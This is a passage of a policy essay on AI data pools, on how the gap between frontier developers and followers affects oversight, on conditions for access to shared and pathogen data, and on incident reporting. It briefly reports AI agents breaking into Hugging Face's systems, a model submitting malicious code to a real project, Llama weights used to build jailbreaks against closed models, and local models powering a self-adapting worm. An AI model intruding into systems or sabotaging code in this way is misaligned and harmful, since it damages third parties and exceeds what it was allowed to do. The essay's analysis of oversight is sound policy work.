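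**Paid access.** Charging for data raises money for the people who supply it, which an open pool does not. A single price favors the buyers with the most money. Discounts for smaller buyers correct this, and the EU already uses them in a limited way. Under the Data Act, manufacturers may charge small firms no more than the cost of providing the data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting public bodies charge very large companies more to reuse public data.

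Discounts make resale more profitable, because a small firm could buy data cheaply and sell it to a large one for less than the full price. Preventing this requires contracts and audits like those for Google's search data, which cost small users more relative to their size. Discounts also depend on leaders paying the full price. If leaders already had enough similar data and didn't buy, public money would have to cover the difference, or suppliers would get less.

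## How a wider or narrower gap changes safety oversight

Access rules affect how much a data pool narrows the gap between frontier developers and followers. People who want strong safety oversight disagree about whether a narrower gap is good. Oversight here means governments or independent bodies testing, monitoring and regulating AI developers. Some prefer a few developers well ahead of the rest, because a small group is easier to inspect and can slow down without losing its lead. Others think such a group would become too powerful for anyone to oversee.

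### Fewer developers to inspect

Close inspection takes many skilled people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

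He also wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, and that let governments block a dangerous model even when a company uses it only internally. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports these ideas on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but expects disputes over which models to block because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

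A country with 60 qualified evaluators could place 20 at each of three frontier developers but only four at each of 15. This argument for a wide gap depends on the number of developers at the frontier. If a data pool moved ten followers from far behind to slightly behind, the absolute gap would narrow, but inspectors who cover only the frontier would have no extra work.

A leading developer may also spread good safety practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in the practices. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is ahead, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this is a bad trade-off because rivals copy the race for capability along with the safety practices,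 and Anthropic's own standards are still far too low.

### The race model

A lead may also give a developer time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

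A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (the Greek letter delta). To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

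s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the second team to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

Safety in this model depends on the absolute gap between the teams' capabilities, not their ratio. A pool that raised every team's capability by the same amount would therefore not affect safety. A pool that halved the lead would halve the leader's precautions, unless the lead was so large that the leader could take complete precautions anyway.

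The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for teams that each have a random capability between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
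| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely mainly because the top teams are closer in capability. On average, the top team leads the second by 0.67 with two teams and by 0.33 with five. But more teams can make a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If capabilities range from 0 to 10 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

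In the table, the risk rises or stays about the same as teams learn more about each other. This is awkward for evaluators, who need to know what each developer's models can do. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping its test results confidential, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to build trust.

Sharing data could affect both the lead (Δ) and enmity (e). It may shrink the lead, but Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. If a data pool cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.3 and enmity from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety level, Δ/e, would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. A voluntary pool between friendly countries might have this effect, but a mandate that a leader fights in court probably wouldn't.

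The model is highly simplified. It has no regulator, and it assumes that only the winner's AI can do harm and that the leader spends its whole lead on safety. Still, many people in the industry recognise the pressure it describes. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development.

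### What a six-week delay bought

Anthropic tested how much a leading developer can slow down on its own when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay.

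Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a leader were three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead.

Forecasters think the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues put the median at two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though they consider this a slight underestimate. They expect more from a second measure, a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests the law should start with 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by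 only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
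| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research |

The waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates come from versions of one forecasting model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland's group also openly favours a much longer pause.

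The small estimate also means Anthropic probably gave up much less than six weeks of its lead. The delay may still have been useful, since engineers can do six weeks of security work whether or not the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up even less of its lead.

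These leads are short compared with the time people think safety work needs. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are needed, far more than the US lead over China provides.

Concentrating the American frontier in one company would not solve this. It would remove the American rivals a few months behind, but Chinese developers would still be 6 to 12 months behind. Even if the remaining company used up its whole lead, it could wait at most about as long as the shorter of Amodei's two figures before Chinese developers caught up. A longer slowdown would need an agreement with China, which both Amodei and Lifland want the US to seek.

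The difference in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI helps with the research. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole frontier sped up from 14 to 28 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a three-month lag would grow from 3.5 points to 7. An evaluator who took three months to examine a model would then publish the results after the frontier had advanced 7 points.

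### Private power and dependent regulators

A lead that gives a company time for safety work also gives it time to gain power over others. Korinek and Vipra consider a future in which AI can do any mental work that people can. The market for AI would then cover the whole economy, and they expect market concentration to give whoever controls the leading systems an "unprecedented accumulation of power", social and political as well as economic. A leader that used its own models to keep widening its lead would have plenty of time to be careful, but perhaps no rival or regulator could make it use that time well.

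The case for a wide gap therefore assumes that the leader wants to be careful. The race model builds in this assumption, because only a disaster can hurt a leader that has won. Korinek and Vipra are less confident in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of their 2024 paper. They think a responsible monopoly might develop AI in a more controlled way, but that concentration may also weaken a company's reasons to take precautions and let it gather resources faster for more powerful models. They also see risks in competition, since rivals may cut corners on safety to get ahead.

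Concentration also makes regulators easier to influence. Companies with a lot of money at stake will lobby for rules that keep competitors out, or against rules that would make them pay for the harm they cause. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest regulating early, before the companies are strong enough to resist.

Governments without a leading domestic developer have less influence over frontier AI companies. Korinek and Vipra note that the EU can write strict laws but risks driving away the foreign companies it depends on. By late 2024, Google and Anthropic had already released the first versions of some models later in Europe than elsewhere. A longer lag between countries therefore leaves fewer governments with real influence over frontier developers. A national data pool that helped a domestic follower catch up might give that country's government more influence.

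Regulators and evaluators also depend on developers for information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) based its estimate partly on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Supporters of a concentrated frontier could also cite this example, because a company with no close rivals would have less reason to hide such evidence from the public. But such a company could also refuse access altogether, and the government would have no comparable developer to learn from instead.

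Capable followers can check a leader's claims by reproducing its work. Academic teams did this with AlphaFold2, but outsiders know too little about IsoDDE to do the same. Followers can reproduce the work only after catching up, so the lag in months determines how long the public must rely on the leader's own claims.

When many companies rely on one model, a fault in it could also affect much of the economy at once. Korinek and Vipra describe a single foundation model that companies adapt for search, customer service, advertising, design and manufacturing. If that model relied on gender stereotypes to predict what people would buy, many manufacturers might make too much of some goods and too little of others.

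Having more developers reduces this risk only if their models fail in different ways. If they all trained on the same data pool, its flawed or poisoned records could affect every model. A shared pool could therefore add more developers than independent systems.

A leader's power probably depends more on the relative gap than on the absolute gap, because customers who need reliable results compare failure rates. When the pool in the earlier example halved the leader's failures, the absolute gap narrowed from 20 points to 15, but the relative gap widened from a factor of 3 to a factor of 4. If capability in the race model means the share of tasks solved, the smaller absolute gap leaves the leader a quarter less room for precautions, even though customers have more reason to depend on it. Such a pool could bring the disadvantages of both a narrow gap and a concentrated market.

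### Attackers and defenders

The pool in that example would also make a stronger model available to people who want to misuse it. Tucker and colleagues argue that the more people have a capability, the more likely it is that one of them has harmful aims. They use deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, to show why data matters. If making one took thousands of hours of footage, few people could do it, but a system they describe needed as few as 32 video frames.

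Defenders gain from the same progress. A program that finds security flaws can help a criminal break into software, but it can also help the software's maker fix the flaws before release. Tucker and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on misuse depends on three things:

- whether attack or defence has the advantage in a given field
- how widely people adopt the defences
- whether attackers' or defenders' capabilities grow faster

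The lag in months matters most for problems that defenders can fix given time. Suppose a leading developer's new model finds 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and companies fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. If attackers get an equally good model after six months, 125 flaws are left, compared with about 350 after three months and all 1,000 with no lag. The lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity, six to seven months in October 2026, therefore gives defenders some time if they have access to the leading models and use it. Organisations that never install updates gain nothing from a longer lag.

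The gap matters much less when a certain level of capability is enough to cause serious harm and defences are slow to build. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be dangerous whether the leader was one month or two years ahead. A data pool that raised the leader and the followers by the same number of points could bring many more developers past the dangerous level while leaving the absolute gap unchanged. In such cases, evaluators need to measure what followers' models can do, since neither the gap nor the lag shows it.

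### Followers at last year's frontier and at today's

A follower that reaches last year's frontier is easier to oversee than one that reaches today's. Evaluators have already tested models of similar ability, so they know which dangers to look for and have the tests ready. But they may have many more developers to cover. By late 2024, for example, 16 developers had surpassed GPT-4.

Tests of the leader's model also indicate reasonably well what a follower's model can do, but they are a poor guide to how it will behave. Amodei stresses that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can see what it is doing. A follower may have matched the capabilities of last year's leader with much less of that work, especially if it trained its model on the leader's answers through distillation. Evaluators would still need to test the behaviour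 of the follower's model separately.

A company that runs its own model can filter requests, close suspicious accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can change the model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see or stop them. Evaluators therefore need to test an open-weight model before release, including what it can do with its safeguards removed.

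Evaluators can get early warning of what open-weight models may later offer everyone by testing the leading developer's model with its safeguards switched off. On Epoch AI's average for early 2026, the lag is about four months, so governments would have only that long to prepare. Describing the best open-weight models as "last year's frontier" therefore overstates how far behind they are.

Attackers can also use open-weight models to defeat the safeguards on closed ones. Korinek and Vipra note that researchers in 2023 used the published weights of Meta's Llama to develop attacks that got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. A model from a developer well behind the frontier can therefore expose the leaders' models to attack, and evaluators who examine only the leaders may miss where the attacks come from.

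A follower that reaches today's frontier needs the same oversight as the leader. Evaluators can't rely on earlier results, because nobody has tested models this capable for long. They would need access to the follower's staff, training process and internal use of models, and would need to check that it protects its weights from theft. Any waiting period would also have to apply to the follower, or it could overtake a leader that was obeying the rule.

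The absolute gap is then close to zero, so in the race model neither developer takes many precautions unless there is little enmity between them or a regulator slows both down equally. If the follower also published its weights, defenders would have no head start. Korinek and Vipra accept that open release is very useful for competition but would no longer be feasible for models that pose severe safety risks.

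Regulators also have to decide whether their threshold should rise with the frontier. If a law covers only models near the current frontier, the number of developers to inspect stays small, but the law stops covering each dangerous capability once the frontier has moved on, just as more followers acquire it. A fixed capability threshold keeps covering those models but requires more inspections every year. A data pool that helps many followers makes the choice harder, because it increases both the number of inspections under a fixed threshold and the number of developers that a moving one would miss.

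## Shared data as an instrument of oversight

Evaluators can examine a developer closely only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. A government that holds data a developer wants can also gain oversight by letting the developer train on the data, on condition that the developer tests its models, protects them from theft, logs how it uses the data or reports incidents.

### When a condition has force

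A condition on access to shared data works only if the developer would rather comply than go without the data. The data must therefore be valuable, hard to replace and possible to withdraw.

Suppose a dataset would add $40 million a year to a developer's income, and a similar dataset would cost $25 million a year elsewhere. The developer will accept conditions on using the first dataset that cost it up to $25 million a year. If they cost more, it will buy the other one.

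Once the government hands over a copy of the data, it can withhold only future updates. If those updates are worth $5 million a year to the developer, it has little reason to accept conditions that cost more than that, unless it fears a penalty. A 50% chance each year of a $20 million fine for breaking the conditions would raise the most it has reason to accept to $15 million a year.

| Situation | What the government can withhold | Yearly cost of conditions the developer will accept |
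|---|---|---|
| Before it hands over the data | The whole dataset | Up to $25 million |
| After the developer has a copy, no penalty | Future updates | Up to $5 million |
| After the developer has a copy, with the fine | Future updates | Up to $15 million |
| The data never leaves the government's computers | The whole dataset | Up to $25 million |

Data that ages quickly gives a government more lasting influence over the developers it supplies. A search engine needs this month's queries, so a threat to stop the supply matters. An archive of protein structures hardly ages, so a developer that has downloaded it loses little if access ends. Data under an open licence, like most of what the UK's National Data Library lists, gives a government no influence.

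A trained model causes a similar problem, because a developer could delete the dataset when the government asked and still keep most of the benefit in its model's weights. Conditions that are meant to last therefore have to cover the model as well as the data.

Conditions on access to a shared data pool can work as oversight even if the pool doesn't narrow the gap, because they bind any developer that needs the data. If the leaders already have similar data, only followers will sign, and the conditions won't cover the developers with the most capable models. If the data is new and very good, the leaders may want it most, since good data is worth most near the frontier in the model by He and colleagues. A government might then gain the most influence over leaders from a pool that widened their relative lead.

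Conditions attached to shared data also don't bind a developer that turns the data down, and a careless developer has the most reason to do that. Such conditions can therefore add to a safety law but can't replace one.

### Using data without receiving it

The last row of the table describes a trusted research environment, a secure system like the one the EU plans for health records. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, point to several that already work for health research, including OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the US. They describe how such an environment could host AI training:

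- The operator sorts data by how dangerous it is and stores only what a project needs, preferably as summaries and not as raw records.
- Training runs on isolated machines that accept no incoming internet connections.
- Users prove their identity, and their institutions sign agreements that limit what the project may do.
- Reviewers check everything that leaves, including for dangerous biological content.

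The operator could also require safety tests before a model leaves and safeguards once the developer deploys it. For models trained on the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would not let the weights leave.

Under this arrangement, the operator can log every job itself, so evaluators get records that don't depend on the developer's honesty. Some health research environments already publish such a log.

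The main obstacle is the size of AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown this approach works for large ones, which might need special computing clusters or a partnership with a big cloud company. Two of the biggest cloud companies, Microsoft and Google, also develop AI, so a government could end up relying on firms it wants to oversee. A frontier developer would also have to run its own methods, and perhaps its model, on someone else's machines, which it may refuse to do. The approach therefore suits small, valuable datasets much better than web text.

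It might suit followers better than leaders, too, if it came with the computing time that many of them lack.

### The terms of the Genesis Mission

The US Genesis Mission already sets some conditions on outside partners. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which launched it, requires the energy secretary to write standard agreements on using data and sharing models, and to vet everyone who seeks access. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the order does not refer to any new or existing regulations. The details are therefore left to the Department of Energy's agreements.

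The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), posted in July, sets out model terms for funded projects. A foreign organisation can't take part without a waiver, and the work must happen in the US. Participants must disclose their foreign connections and update the disclosures within 15 business days of a change. If the department sees a security risk, it can restrict access to data, monitor the project more closely, take back payments or end the agreement. The company can't appeal against the department's decision on a security review.

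These terms show that a government can attach serious conditions to a shared scientific platform. But they deal with foreign influence, conflicts of interest and where people work, and the security section doesn't require anyone to test what a model can do. Project teams may also negotiate a separate data use agreement, which could add other terms.

The department has much more bargaining power over some partners than others. Its first funding round gave 342 organisations access to the American Science Cloud, the mission's shared platform for data, models and computing, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research*. A university that depends on that platform has good reason to accept strict terms. The largest companies have less reason to do so, because the department wants resources from them. In July 2026 it announced more than $800 million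 in commitments from partners, including computing power and access to AI models, though the announcement's opening summary gives no breakdown by company (Department of Energy, 2026).

Another part of the mission gives up control of the models it produces. The Department of Energy is building open-weight models for science with the American company Arcee AI, starting with Genesis-Science-1. It invites laboratories and companies to contribute training data and to state how the department may handle it. The department lists five stages of review, none specifically about misuse: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration and final selection. Although contributors can set terms before training, nobody can enforce terms on how people use a model once anyone can download it.

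### Graded access to pathogen data

Open release is riskiest for data about dangerous viruses. Records of which mutations let a virus evade the immune system could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon.

Several experiments suggest that a model's abilities depend on such data. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, was trained without viral proteins and did noticeably worse on virus-related tests. Evo 2, which learns from genomes, was trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, with a similar effect. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* shares some authors with a later study in which Evo 2 was trained further on human viruses. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore offers limited protection for an open-weight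 model if anyone can find the data and train the model on it.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data itself through five Biosecurity Data Levels. These are unrelated to the similarly named biosafety levels for laboratories.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Who gets access | Examples of technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone | None required |
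| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, limits on download speed, alerts for unusual use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or evade tests | People with verified credentials | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe illness or resist treatment | People with approval for a specific use | Trusted research environment |
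| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | People who pass screening in advance | Trusted research environment with the strictest identity checks |

Most biological data would stay at level 0. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's designers, puts the restricted share at about 1%. The rules would cover only newly created data, and governments would lift them for a disease causing a serious outbreak.

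An independent Pathogen Data Board would write rules that bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to a neutral body. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, also argues for data controls.

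A related proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), would control the finished software by matching access to each tool's level of risk and checking that users are legitimate. This protects against misuse of existing models, while controlling data makes it harder to build new ones.

### Objections from open science

Scientists shared data quickly during COVID-19, and restrictions might have slowed them down. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, raises this concern while praising both proposals. The exception for outbreaks only partly addresses it, because researchers most need to share data in the first weeks, before anyone has agreed that a significant outbreak is under way. An automatic exception for newly discovered human diseases might work better, though an attacker could exploit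 it.

Access committees can also be slow and unpredictable. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that, under existing rules, committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary. Their proposed deadlines and appeals are meant to prevent these problems. Neither would help a small laboratory that couldn't afford to comply, so they also want Congress to pay for a shared research environment.

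The levels might be wrong, too. They rest on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to the ability it acquires, especially laboratory measurements of what a virus does. But some models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If models generalise well enough from ordinary sequences, strict rules at levels 3 and 4 would inconvenience researchers without preventing much. Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework would then need revision, and they call for experiments to test which data matters.

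Finally, controls would not remove data that is already online. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports Pannu's view that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it". That rule is reasonable for new experiments, although other countries could still publish what one country restricts. The case for controls is therefore strongest for detailed measurements that laboratories have not yet made, and weakest for sequences that anyone can already download.

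Graded access doesn't depend on a pool narrowing the gap, but the two are connected. Bloomfield and colleagues think data controls could be among the most effective available because computing power and code are easy to get, while biological data is expensive and takes expertise to produce. If they are right, data is the binding constraint, and an open pool would help followers a great deal, as the Protein Data Bank did, but would also help attackers for the same reason. Restricting the data would help followers less, though probably not by much if only 1% of data is affected.

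### Why developers keep safety records to themselves

Records of what goes wrong with AI models are nonrival as well. If one developer finds a prompt that gets past its safeguards, every other developer can use the record to check its own model.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows the value of such records. OpenAI was testing its models' security skills without adequate safeguards, and its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident showed other developers what to look for. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that they quickly found similar incidents that nobody had noticed or made public.

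Developers still have several reasons to stay silent. A published failure can damage a company's reputation and drive customers to a rival. It can also serve as evidence in a lawsuit or prompt a regulator to investigate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers launched in 2023, says in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that fears of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability quickly undermine sharing. Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators may suspect collusion when rivals exchange confidential information.

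Suppose, with invented numbers, that six developers each have one incident to report. Each report benefits the other five developers by 3 apiece and harms the one that makes it by 10. If all six report, each gains 15 and loses 10, for a net gain of 5. But a developer that stays silent while the others report keeps the full 15, so each has a reason to stay silent even though all six would be better off if everyone reported.

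Confidential sharing could reduce a company's loss from 10 to, say, 2, but the company would still do slightly better by not reporting its incidents. The remedy is to admit only members that contribute, though this requirement is harder to check than to impose, because outsiders don't know how many incidents a company has had.

### What developers and governments share

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve tests or to train a model to resist a known attack. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have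 exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) and security vulnerabilities. The Forum credits these exchanges with concrete improvements but has given no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much they have helped.

Government bodies publish some findings too. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released its investigation of a test in which one of Anthropic's models submitted malicious code to a real software project.

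On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, an international declaration on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, the UK, Canada and Japan among the governments. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign.

The Paris Call makes firmer commitments on test results than on incidents. Its signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. On incidents, they only "recognize the value" of sharing information promptly and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadlines, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA called it toothless. That is fair criticism of the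 incident section, though a working repository would be useful even without legal force.

| Arrangement | Participants | What they share or plan to share | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six leading developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, in confidence | In use; the Forum plans to include other frontier developers |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | Non-sensitive test results, publicly; incident information, if they agree how | Signed, with no deadlines |
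| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-backed group | Information about threats involving AI agents | Proposed in August |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Common rules for reporting incidents | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |

Muncaster (2026) reported the exchange in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the planned standards authority, which would have no government oversight. The authority's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to their entry.

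Laws that require developers to report incidents to the authorities also leave gaps. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons by developers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also suggests trying a safe harbour to protect companies that report early and candidly.

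The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses are instead better suited to voluntary channels, because broad legal duties would bury the important reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, but it is right that a company will tell its rivals less if every conversation could trigger a legal duty. Still, a reporting threshold that excludes a break-in at another company is probably too high. Protecting early reports from penalties, as GovAI suggests, could address both concerns.

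Sharing safety records can be worthwhile even if it doesn't narrow the gap. A leader that explains how attackers got past its filters gives away little capability, and the warning helps whether the recipient is three months or two years behind. Followers might save some money on testing, which would narrow the gap very slightly. Reports about dangerous capabilities could give away more, since knowing what a rival's model can do and how testers found out might help a developer build the same thing. The Forum's limits on use are meant to prevent that, but outsiders can't see whether members respect them.

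Followers probably have the most to gain from these records because fewer people test their models, but the Forum's agreement still covers only leading companies. Some failures also happen where no developer is watching. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build from them.
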